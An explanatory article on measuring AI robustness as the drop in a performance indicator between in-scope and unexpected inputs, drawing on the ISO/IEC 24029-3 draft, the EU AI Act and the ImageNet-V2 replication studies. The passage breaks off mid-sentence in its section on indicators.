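# Testing AI robustness by comparing performance indicators on in-scope and unexpected inputs

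## What the comparison is and where it comes from

An AI system is robust if it keeps its level of performance under unusual conditions. One simple way to check this is to choose a measurable indicator of how well the system does its job, measure it both on the kind of inputs the developers built the system to handle and on inputs they did not prepare it for, and subtract one result from the other. The smaller the difference, the more robust the system.

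Suppose a program that turns spoken German into text gets 94% of the words right on clear recordings and 85% on recordings with a television on in the background (these figures, like the others for this program below, are made up). The difference of nine percentage points may be fine for voice memos and far too much for a doctor's dictation, so the comparison can't show whether the program is robust enough until someone decides how large a difference is acceptable.

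The measurable quantity is called a key performance indicator, or KPI. The tester has to choose it before the test, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the one that came out well. A KPI indicates performance, which the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines as a quantitative measure of how well an AI system processes its inputs to produce outputs. A KPI can be a poor measure of how well the system does its job. For example, the share of words a German dictation program gets right falls by the same amount whether it misses an "auch" ("also") or a "nicht" ("not"), but a diagnosis that loses its "nicht" means the opposite of what the doctor said.

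Performance and robustness are also easy to confuse. A speech recogniser that gets 60% of the words right on both clear and noisy recordings shows no drop, so it counts as perfectly robust by subtraction, but it makes too many errors to be useful. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness under European law, assumes that a robustness evaluation starts from a fully trained system with an established performance under standard conditions. The comparison is done in addition to an ordinary performance test and can't replace it.

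### Inputs inside and outside the scope

ISO's running example is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. A clear recording of a speaker from Hanover is an in-scope input because the developers built the system for it and the conditions are ordinary. Anything outside those ordinary conditions is an unexpected input. Unexpected inputs fall into three kinds, and a good system should not treat them all alike.

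A rare condition is an unusual case within the intended scope. ISO mentions distant speech in the background, noise from a low-quality microphone and a corrupted audio file. Vocabulary can also be rare, such as English technical terms that have become part of German but look atypical of the language. The speaker is still an intended user and can fairly expect a correct transcript.

A shifted input comes from a different source or population but still has a right answer that the system could give. ISO's example is Austrian German, which differs from the German spoken in Germany in words and pronunciation. Every Austrian sentence still has a correct transcript, and the speech recogniser may well produce it. Testing on Austrian speech doesn't commit the developers to supporting it. ISO's reason for the test is that users should understand the consequences if they use the system in Austria anyway.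 The tester decides how widely to test, and can stop at Austria, add Switzerland, or try to cover every German-speaking community.

An out-of-scope input is one the system should not try to answer. For example, if the recogniser is given a sentence in Turkish, it may well return German words that sound vaguely similar, all of which would be wrong. It should instead decline or pass the recording to a person. Out-of-scope inputs need separate indicators because the share of words transcribed correctly can't count either response as a success.

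ISO gives another example, in which each input is ordinary but the mix of inputs differs from what the developers expected. Suppose they expect equal numbers of men and women to use the recogniser, and it gets 96% of words right for men and 88% for women, which averages 92%. The same program would score 94.4% in an office where four in five speakers are men, and 89.6% where four in five are women. ISO treats this as a robustness concern because performance in use differs from what the developers measured.

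Researchers call data out-of-distribution, or OOD, when they differ statistically from the data a system learned from. The term covers both shifted and out-of-scope inputs. The ISO draft uses "OOD robustness" in much the same sense and "in-domain robustness" for unusual cases within the scope, but it applies the terms inconsistently. Its definitions treat background noise as in-domain, yet it also uses background noise as an example when explaining how to measure a performance drop between in-domain and out-of-domain data. Because the labels are unreliable, it helps to state in writing which unexpected inputs the test covers, as ISO requires. Tamponi and colleagues likewise argue that "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test, since a model may cope with varied data from its own field and fail completely on data from an unrelated one.

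### The procedure in the ISO draft

The idea of measuring robustness as a drop in performance is older than the draft. The draft belongs to a series on neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and lie behind most current AI. The series opened in March 2021 with an overview, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). According to Tamponi and colleagues, the overview divides robustness tests into formal, empirical and statistical methods. Formal methods provide mathematical proofs but rely on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. Under statistical methods, a system is robust if its performance drops only a little from its score on an undisturbed reference set. Part 2 of the series covers formal methods, and the new draft, Part 3, covers statistical methods.

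The draft has a clause with the heading "Robustness assessment based on performance drops". Read together with ISO's general requirements, it gives this procedure:

1. The organisation documents the system's intended domain of use and the unexpected conditions it wants to test.
2. It chooses a metric that suits the task. Separate ISO documents deal with metrics for classification, regression and language processing.
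3. It sets a threshold, the largest drop it will accept, before the assessment begins.
4. It assembles two sets of data, one for normal and one for abnormal conditions. They may differ in size and come from different sources, but the main difference between them has to be the condition under test.
5. It runs the same assessment on both sets and takes the difference.
6. If the drop is smaller than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect.

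In symbols, write $K_{\text{in}}$ for the KPI on in-scope inputs, $K_{\text{un}}$ for the same KPI on unexpected inputs and $T$ for the threshold. The performance drop is

$$D = K_{\text{in}} - K_{\text{un}}$$

and the system passes if $D < T$. This assumes a KPI for which higher is better. With an error rate, the tester has to subtract the other way round.

The words "in that respect" limit the verdict to the condition tested. Suppose the threshold for the German recogniser is a drop of ten points. It passes with noise, where it lost nine points, but fails with Austrian speakers, where it gets 82% of the words right, a drop of twelve. The tester ends up with a verdict for each condition rather than a general certificate of robustness. The tester also can't add the drops to predict the effect of combined conditions. With an Austrian speaker and a television on, accuracy might fall by 21 points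 or by much more. ISO therefore requires testing each disturbance separately wherever possible, and then testing the combinations that make sense.

The result depends mostly on the threshold, and ISO doesn't set a number for it. The organisation has to derive one from the task, the use case and existing good practice, and justify its choice in the documentation. Two firms could follow the procedure with the same recogniser and the same recordings, but reach opposite conclusions about Austrian German because one allows a drop of ten points and the other fifteen. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the firms may have different customers, but a buyer would learn very little from the claim "robust under ISO/IEC 24029-3" without also knowing the threshold.

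A medical example that Tamponi and colleagues discuss has the same structure. Researchers trained a neural network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from Shenzhen and on a large American collection. The KPI was the area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and the robustness result was the difference in KPI between the two test sets. The weakness here is in the fourth step of the procedure. The Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones are labeled for features associated with the disease and also include other lung abnormalities. A drop in the KPI would therefore combine the effects of different patients and a different definition of a positive case, which subtraction can't separate.

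A comparison of two scores is a robustness assessment when its aim is to learn how the system responds to an undesirable condition. A developer might instead compare a recogniser's scores on recordings with and without some feature to find out where the recogniser needs work. ISO classes that as analysis of performance, although the arithmetic can be identical.

The main alternative in the draft is a direct test, which doesn't need two scores. It can be used when the tester understands a disturbance well enough to produce it on demand. The tester applies the disturbance to each input, checks whether the system responds as it should, and counts passes and failures. The organisation again sets a threshold in advance, this time for the percentage of failures. One of ISO's examples simulates typing errors by randomly swapping neighbouring characters in text, then checks whether the output changes.

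The two approaches can give different results for the same system. Suppose that adding noise to 100 recordings of single words turns ten correct transcripts into wrong ones and, by luck, ten wrong ones into correct ones. The performance drop is zero, but a direct test for unchanged output records 20 failures. The direct test can also pass a wrong transcript, if it is wrong in the same way with and without noise. A practical advantage of the direct test is that it only compares two outputs, so nobody needs to supply the correct answers. But testers must be able to create the disturbance. Adding hiss to a recording is easy, but making a speaker from Hanover sound convincingly Austrian is hard. This fits with ISO's advice that the performance drop is especially useful for OOD robustness.

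### Robustness in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires high-risk systems to be robust, including many used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and make them as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues object that the article sets only general objectives, without parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. Providers therefore need something to measure to show that a system's robustness is "appropriate". The performance drop is a natural candidate because it works for any system with a sensible KPI and can be measured without examining the system's internals, but the article does not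 specify it.

The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has referenced a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must prove that the system breaks the law. Robustness is one of the ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards. ISO/IEC 24029-3 doesn't have this status, and publication by ISO alone would not confer it. European bodies prefer to build on international standards where they can, but the Commission wants new ones where the international text doesn't match the Act. The ISO draft also deals only with neural networks, while Article 15 covers high-risk systems of every type.

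As far as the public record shows, neither text is finished. The ISO draft is dated 8 December 2025, and BSI published the British version, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), on 2 February 2026. Voting on the ISO draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). ISO warns on the cover that the text may change without notice, so the published standard could differ in detail from the procedure above.

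The European standard on robustness is much further behind. Its provisional number is prEN 18229-5. The German standards institute, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry and lists no draft. A DIN entry from May 2025 put accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, but by July 2026 that number belonged to a standard on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, offers providers a non-binding robustness guide for the interim, which still refers them to the old number, prEN 18229-2.

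The whole set of standards has been delayed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, attributes a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected partly to the late standards, and it postpones the high-risk duties. By the Parliament's timeline, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers. The first of those dates is about sixteen months after work on prEN 18229-5 started. If that standard is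 also late, providers will have to choose and justify their own test and threshold.

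## Defining the scope and building the two test sets

The measured performance drop depends on which inputs the tester puts in each set, so the organisation has to separate in-scope from unexpected inputs before collecting any data. It does this by writing down the system's scope in enough detail that an outsider could decide whether an input belongs. For a speech system, the description would list the permitted speaker countries, microphone types, background noise levels and file formats, because "German speech" alone is too vague.

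### Writing down the scope

ISO suggests describing the scope as a set of attributes with limits. Attributes can be numbers, such as background loudness, or categories, such as microphone type (headset, phone or laptop). The description can also include how often each value should occur and how much missing or noisy data to expect. The tester can then use the limits to find unexpected inputs, because a value close to a limit gives a rare condition and a value beyond it gives a shifted or out-of-scope input.

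An organisation can find the attributes by breaking down the intended use, which for a self-driving car gives weather, lighting and road conditions. The organisation can also work backwards from failures in the field to conditions nobody had thought of. ISO recommends starting with the intended use, which makes sense because a new system has no field failures to learn from.

Automated vehicle engineers call such a description an operational design domain. It sets out the conditions in which the vehicle must operate safely, and a narrow one can reduce risk. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) gives the example of limiting self-driving cars to sunny, dry regions.

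Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, show what the detailed version might look like for a car's camera. They sort factors that can degrade the picture into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three possible states. Within each group, they list the combinations of states, leaving out those that make no sense. The use group has six factors, including lens scratches and obstructions, and the published grid keeps 108 of their 144 possible combinations.

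Each row of a grid is a set of conditions, and a safety requirement specifies the rows in which it must hold. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the system must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position under all the conditions in a given row. A developer then can't claim that the system "detects pedestrians" without stating the conditions.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a basis for testing. First, its five grids have only 252 rows in total because each grid stays within its own group. A scratched lens counts as use and poor light as environment, so no row covers a scratched lens in poor light. Crossing all five grids would cover such combinations but produce about 80 million rows. Second, some states are defined by how well the AI copes. Lens scratches are "low" if the AI can tolerate them and "high" if they impair detection, so a system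 would pass the test with "low" scratches by definition. A tester would need a physical measure instead, such as the length of the scratches.

A list of conditions also doesn't specify how often each condition should appear in the test set, which can change the score a lot. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, explains this effect and asks for a written scope in three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and the procedure for drawing test samples. Its example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, a system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80%. With equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores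 50%, and it would need to be right about at least 60% of red parts to reach 80%.

Either way of sampling is valid, but using a different one for each set would invalidate a robustness test. If the tester picks the in-scope parts at random and then picks equal numbers of red and blue parts photographed in dim light, the system above could show a drop of 30 points even if the light made no difference. The two sets need the same mix of everything except the condition under test, unless the tester wants to study the mix itself.

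Schweighofer and colleagues also describe mistakes they found in audits. One was training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it was meant for use all over Europe. A written scope would have exposed the problem, since "Europe" wouldn't match the countries in the data. People can still interpret a written scope differently, so Schweighofer and colleagues propose settling disagreements by how an average informed user would understand it, an idea borrowed from product liability law.

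### Choosing which conditions to test

No organisation can test every unusual condition, so it has to choose what to test. Tamponi and colleagues divide this choice into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what?") and which changes it has to withstand ("robustness to what?"). For the dictation program, the share of correct words might have to stay stable when a television is on in the room.

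According to Tamponi and colleagues, the changes relevant to robustness depend on the use case, the data and the model. A system that reads CT scans may need to cope with a different scanner, a larger patient, a lower radiation dose or a second illness. Text can change through typing errors, substituted words or a different style, and images through blur or bad weather. Different types of model are sensitive to different changes. Deliberate attempts to fool the system matter a great deal for self-driving cars, but perhaps not for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues concede that there is no unambiguous way to define the relevant changes, partly because the environment can produce ones that nobody anticipated.

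Making inputs harder until the system breaks, and drawing the boundary there, would let the tester avoid these choices only if the system had a clear breaking point. Critics often call neural networks brittle, which implies that they work well up to some limit and badly beyond it. To look for such a limit, Lohn (2020) took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. He then tested five common image classifiers on the degraded photographs without retraining the classifiers.

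In most cases accuracy fell gradually. With one type of blur it fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. The rate of decline depended on the type of damage and on the classifier. Every classifier did worse when many small patches covered the picture than when one large patch hid about the same area. VGG-16 and VGG-19 held up fairly well when the pictures became brighter or darker, while Inception did badly. These classifiers are now very old. Lohn also claims that the decline isn't starkly different from that of humans, but that claim is weaker because no humans took his picture test. Still, the curves show why a tester can't count on finding a clear point where a network stops being competent, and so has to set the boundary by how people will use the system.

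Because the decline is gradual, the tester can also make the drop larger or smaller by choosing how difficult the unexpected set is. A faint hiss might lower the dictation program's score by one point and a loud one by thirty. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, therefore recommends testing at several strengths of disturbance and plotting performance against strength. This is harder for shifted inputs such as accents, whose strength can't be adjusted like the volume of a hiss. Lohn suggests that testers could instead use rough levels, from "near" to "very far" from the training data, and require a certain performance at each. Austrian German might count as near and a strong Swiss dialect as far.

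### Three ways to make the unexpected set

A tester can record matched pairs of inputs, alter existing inputs, or collect a separate set. The choice determines what else differs between the two test sets besides the condition under test.

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the condition under test. For example, a person reads a sentence in a quiet room, then reads it again into the same microphone with a television on. Since the speaker and the words are the same, nearly all of any consistent fall in accuracy must come from the television. A little may come from the speech itself, which changes slightly because people tend to raise their voices over noise. The main drawback is that good pairs are expensive to produce, and for some conditions they don't exist. An actor could read a sentence in a Hanover accent and then in a Viennese one, but at least one of the accents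 might be an imitation. The pair would also leave out much of the problem, because Austrians use some different words and a minimal pair has to keep the words the same.

Transforming existing data takes less work than collecting new data. A program can add television noise to every recording in the in-scope set at a volume the tester chooses, and the correct transcripts stay the same. Each altered recording forms a pair with its original, which in principle isolates the condition as well as a minimal pair does. But the artificial condition may not resemble the real one. Brown and colleagues distinguish between altering a measurement, such as adding random noise to an audio file, and altering the situation, such as having someone repeat a phrase with different levels of background noise. They recommend also altering the situation wherever possible, because it can be hard to tell what real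 situation an altered file corresponds to.

Developers don't always follow this advice. Schweighofer and colleagues found that some had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions.

Simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the 2010s, had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 21.6% on recordings with real background noise and 42.6% on recordings with simulated noise, according to figures that Lohn reproduces. Humans also had a higher error rate on the simulated set, at 31.3% against 11.8%. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but a tester who had only the simulated set could have concluded that the recogniser made about twice as many errors in real noise as it did.

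A strong enough transformation also removes the information anyone would need to answer correctly. If the noise drowns out the speech entirely, the drop in performance doesn't measure robustness. To avoid this, Lohn limited most kinds of damage to levels people could still cope with, which is a sensible rule for any input that is supposed to have a right answer.

The third option is to collect a separate set, such as by recording people in Vienna. These real recordings include vocabulary, pronunciation and other features of Austrian speech that the tester might not have thought to imitate. This is often the only practical option for shifted inputs. But the Viennese speakers may also be older, use cheaper microphones or talk about different subjects. If the tester simply subtracts one set's score from the other's, the result combines the effects of these differences with the effect of Austrian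 German. The tester can match the two sets on age, microphone and subject only if someone has noted that information, and some differences are hard to measure.

### When the new set is simply harder

Two sets of photographs can come from the same website and have correct labels, yet one can be much harder to classify than the other. In a well-known case, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They wanted a second set of ordinary ImageNet pictures, to find out whether years of work on the first had produced classifiers that only did well on those particular pictures. Both sets were in-scope, so a reliable classifier should have been almost as accurate on the second as on the first.

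The researchers who built ImageNet-V2 copied the original ImageNet method as closely as they could. ImageNet's creators had collected pictures from the internet and asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of them showed a given object. The new team took pictures uploaded to Flickr, one of the original sources, during a similar period. They showed the workers grids of 48 pictures with instructions based on the originals, and at least ten workers saw each picture. After removing mistakes by hand, they had a new test set of 10,000 pictures.

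Every classifier did much worse on it, with drops of 11 to 14 points for most of them. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write $A_S$ for accuracy on the old test set and $A_{S'}$ for accuracy on the new one. Then write $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ for the accuracy that a classifier would have on an unlimited supply of pictures of the old and new kinds. In terms of accuracy, the split is

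$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first bracket is overfitting, where developers have tuned their classifiers to the particular pictures in the old test set. If that were the main cause, newer classifiers should have gained less and less on the new set, but each point gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The last bracket is chance variation in which pictures were drawn, which could account for only about one point with 10,000 pictures. This left the middle bracket, a difference between the two kinds of picture, as the most likely main cause.

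The team measured how clear each picture was by its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. They made three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule each time. The old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
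| Match the spread of frequencies in the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule for selecting pictures moved the average score by about 14 points, more than the difference between the best and worst of nearly all the networks that came after AlexNet. A tester could therefore report a large drop or a small gain just by being more or less strict about which pictures to include, without introducing any unusual condition.

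The first row was still puzzling, because the matched pictures looked slightly clearer than the old ones by this measure, but accuracy on them was almost twelve points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this to the matching itself. With only about ten workers per picture, the selection frequency is a noisy measurement. A picture that 60% of all workers would select will sometimes be selected by eight out of ten. The Flickr candidates included many mediocre pictures, so many of those that scored eight out of ten did so by chance. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many mediocre pictures from the old test set, so the same score there was more likely to reflect a clear picture. As a result, the new pictures tended to be less clear than the old ones with matching scores.

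A simplified model shows how strong the effect can be. Let $s$ be the share of all possible workers who would select a picture, and let $n$ be the number who actually see it. Suppose that $s$ follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the candidate pool, and with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$ in the old test set, which makes the old pictures clearer on average. After matching, the new set has the distribution

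$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

The new set is therefore a blend of the old test set and the unfiltered pool. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and ten workers see each picture, the pool makes up 4/14, or 29%, of the blend. With 40 workers it makes up 9%, and its share keeps shrinking as workers are added but never reaches zero.

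Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers, mixing old and new pictures in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had earlier appeared to be two points ahead. They had changed the task slightly, for instance by screening the workers, which might explain why both figures were higher than before. But they found signs of the same bias in the original team's raw data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

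Finally, they estimated how the classifiers would have done if the new pictures had been as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the pictures using the new measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and a standard statistical correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6. A fuller model of the noise left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By that estimate, about 8.1 of the 11.7 points came from the selection of pictures. The share depends on the method, but even reweighting alone removed about half of the drop. The remaining drop could be due to other differences between the pictures or to overfitting.

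The two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Recht and colleagues had already suspected that their pictures were slightly harder because of small differences in how people labelled them. Engstrom and colleagues showed how that could happen despite the matching. The classifiers are now out of date, but the result is still cited. In 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues listed it as an example of AI models performing poorly on data that differ statistically from their training data. That is true in the sense that harder pictures do differ statistically, but readers could take it to mean that the classifiers failed because the world had changed.

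The same thing could easily happen in a robustness test. Suppose the tester wants Austrian recordings that are as clear as the German ones, asks three people to rate each recording, and picks Austrian recordings with matching ratings. If the Austrian pool is worse on average, the tester will pick too many recordings that were rated clearer than they are. The tester can guard against this by having new people rate the recordings after the selection, or by building a control set. For the control set, the team that records in Vienna could also make new recordings in Hanover, with the same equipment and selection rule. The dictation program gets 94% on the old German recordings and 82% on the Austrian ones. If it gets only 89% on the new Hanover recordings, then five of the twelve points are not due to Austrian German.

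### Leaks, labels and reuse

Even with two well-matched test sets, the measured drop in performance can be misleading if there is data leakage, meaning that the system received information in training that it wouldn't have in real use. In the simplest case, copies of the same recording end up in both the training data and a test set. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a subtler case, an early version of a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for checking the results. Many patients had several X-rays, so the same people appeared in both groups. The system could therefore recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays together, performance got worse.

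Developers sometimes also leak test data into training by putting frames from one video into both sets, or by rescaling the data using averages that include the test set. ISO says the content of the test data should be independent of the training data as far as reasonably practical, so checking for identical files isn't enough. Developers of language models often can't be certain what was in the training data.

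A leak affects the performance drop differently depending on which test set it is in. The dictation program's score drops nine points with a television on, which is within the ten-point limit. If leaked recordings raise the clear score from 94% to 96%, the drop becomes 11 points and the program fails, even though it is no less robust. If the leak is in the noisy set instead, the drop shrinks and the program looks more robust than it is. This could happen if the tester made the noisy set by adding television noise to recordings from the training data. A leak into both sets may leave the drop about right while making both scores too high.

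Another fault is to label the two sets differently, as happened in the tuberculosis comparison between Shenzhen and the United States. It can also happen with transcripts. Austrians say "Jänner" for January and Germans say "Januar". If the people who transcribe the Austrian recordings change "Jänner" to "Januar", the program is marked wrong every time it correctly writes "Jänner". Recht and colleagues list other things that can affect labels, including who the labellers are, how much they earn and how the task looks. Mixing old and new pictures in the same task, as Engstrom and colleagues did, helps with all of these and keeps the workers from knowing which set a picture came from.

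An organisation can also spoil the comparison by changing the scope after it sees the results. Suppose the dictation program does badly with cheap microphones. The developers could improve the program, or they could rewrite the scope to say "recordings made with a headset" and stop testing cheap microphones, which would remove the failure from the report without changing the program. ISO allows developers to adjust the scope during development. Narrowing it can be responsible if the program does not accept input from cheap microphones, but it is misleading if customers will go on using them. ISO requires later re-evaluations to document how the scope has changed. Dating each version of the scope and reporting the scores under both the old and the new one would also help.

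An unexpected test set stops being unexpected if developers use it often enough. Brown and colleagues say that once developers have received the test data to run their own evaluation, nobody should use those data for future tests. The best remedy is to use a new set each time. If that is too expensive, the tester can give developers the inputs without the answers and score their results, or ask for the finished model and test it without showing them the data. Brown and colleagues also recommend varying the test data between rounds, because developers can tune a system using only its scores.

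Evidence from ImageNet suggests that overfitting to a reused test set may be less of a danger than people think. Developers had used the old test set for almost a decade, yet Recht and colleagues found no sign that newer classifiers had improved less on new pictures than on the old ones. They found the same with CIFAR-10, a smaller collection that had probably seen even more tuning. They couldn't rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's score on the new pictures by a similar amount.

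This is only partly reassuring for robustness tests, because an unexpected set also stops testing the unexpected once the program is trained on similar inputs. If the dictation program does badly with a television on, the obvious fix is to train it on recordings with a television on. The program may then really cope better with televisions, but that test set now measures performance in a familiar condition, so a smaller drop is no longer much evidence of how the program handles surprises. The tester should keep the old set to check that the improvement lasts, and find a new condition for testing the unexpected.

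### Conditions nobody listed

A tester's list of conditions will always be incomplete. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that the list of camera problems they build on omits reflections that create ghost images of objects, because it covers only regular types of degradation. Brown and colleagues add that testers may not know the full range of possible inputs or how likely each one is, and that the resulting error is hard to quantify.

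The evidence that a system which copes with many listed conditions will also cope with unlisted ones is mixed at best. In Lohn's experiment, Inception was comparatively stable against noise but did badly when pictures became brighter or darker. Recht and colleagues tested a classifier that had been trained to resist deliberately deceptive changes to pictures. Its score dropped on the new version of CIFAR-10 by almost exactly as much as they would have expected for an ordinary classifier with the same score on the old version, so the training didn't seem to help with the new pictures.

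Testers can get somewhat better evidence by treating a known condition as if it were unexpected. Brown and colleagues mention a form of validation in which developers hold back entire categories of data rather than random examples. For the dictation program, they could remove every recording with traffic noise from the training data, train the program, and test it on those recordings. They could then do the same with music and with crowded cafés. Each result shows how well a program trained in this way handles a type of noise that was absent from its training data. If performance drops only slightly each time, it will probably drop only slightly with the noise of a washing machine too. Conclusions about a speaker wearing an oxygen mask would be much riskier, because the mask changes the voice itself and may be unlike anything the developers held back.

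Testers discover the remaining conditions only when people use the system. ISO therefore requires organisations to keep collecting data from actual use and to test the system on that data with the original thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. When the dictation program fails on a patient with an oxygen mask, the tester can add masks to the list of conditions and start collecting recordings.

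## Choosing the performance indicators

The tester needs a KPI to compute on both test sets. For the German dictation program, the obvious one is the share of words it gets right, which fell from 94% on clear recordings to 85% with a television on. Another is the share of sentences with no errors. If word errors are independent, the program gets a ten-word sentence entirely right about 54% of the time on the clear recordings and 20% of the time with the television on. The drop is therefore nine points by the first KPI and 34 by the second, so with a threshold of ten points, the program passes on words and fails on sentences.

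### What the indicator has to do

The KPI should reflect what the system is for, including how much harm each kind of error does. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2022) gives the example of a military program that finds vehicles in aerial images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the main worry because they can overwhelm people who have to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, users have time to dismiss false alarms, and a missed vehicle is worse. The tester would need a different KPI for each mission, even with the same program and images.

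The stakes also affect how high the score has to be. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives an example from Germany's 2020 roadmap for AI standards. The KPI is the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. The roadmap recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A program whose score drops from 50 on ordinary text to 43 on text full of abbreviations would still be good enough for social media posts but not for medical letters.

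Raising the minimum doesn't fix a KPI that measures the wrong thing, though. BLEU depends on how many words and short phrases the two translations share, so losing a "not" affects the score only slightly, as it does in dictation.

Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, developers choose and justify their KPIs and set a target range for each. For robustness, they set a range for every type of disturbance they expect the system to handle. The catalogue sets no minimum scores, because a score that suits one application would be too lenient or too strict for another.

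The tester must also be able to measure the KPI the same way on both sets. Customer satisfaction can't be measured this way if one set consists of simulated requests, because that set has no customers to survey.

Finally, the score needs room to fall. If the tester checks only whether the dictation program recognises that the speaker is speaking German, the program might score 100% on both sets even if the television ruins the transcripts. Such a KPI is saturated, and the same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. A program that gets 55% of yes-or-no questions right can lose only five points before it reaches the level of guessing, so it will almost certainly pass a ten-point threshold. The tester can check for this beforehand by trying the KPI on a few spare inputs, including some bad enough that the score ought to fall. If the score doesn't fall, the tester needs a finer KPI or harder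 examples in both sets.

### Five common indicators

Many AI systems sort inputs into positives and negatives, such as X-rays with and without signs of tuberculosis. Suppose a program examines 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show the disease. It flags 80 of those and 90 of the other 900. The counts come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial that recomputes 22 metrics.

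| KPI | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all X-rays that the program gets right | 890 of 1,000, or 89.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged X-rays that show the disease | 80 of 170, or 47.1% |
| Recall, also called sensitivity | Share of diseased X-rays that the program flags | 80 of 100, or 80.0% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy X-rays that the program leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90.0% |

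The program makes these decisions by giving each X-ray a score and flagging those above a cut-off. Reducing the cut-off raises recall but lowers specificity. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the KPI in the Shenzhen comparison, needs no cut-off because it measures only how well the scores rank diseased X-rays above healthy ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Accuracy is the easiest of the five to understand, but it can be nearly useless when positives are rare. If 1% of X-rays show the disease, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Its precision is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. This can happen in a robustness test, since a program may well stop flagging anything on unfamiliar images. One software package might print a precision of zero, which looks like a collapse in performance, while another leaves the field blank. The tester should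 decide in advance how to count such cases.

### When the indicator moves and the system hasn't

Precision depends on how common positives are in the test set. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity. Then

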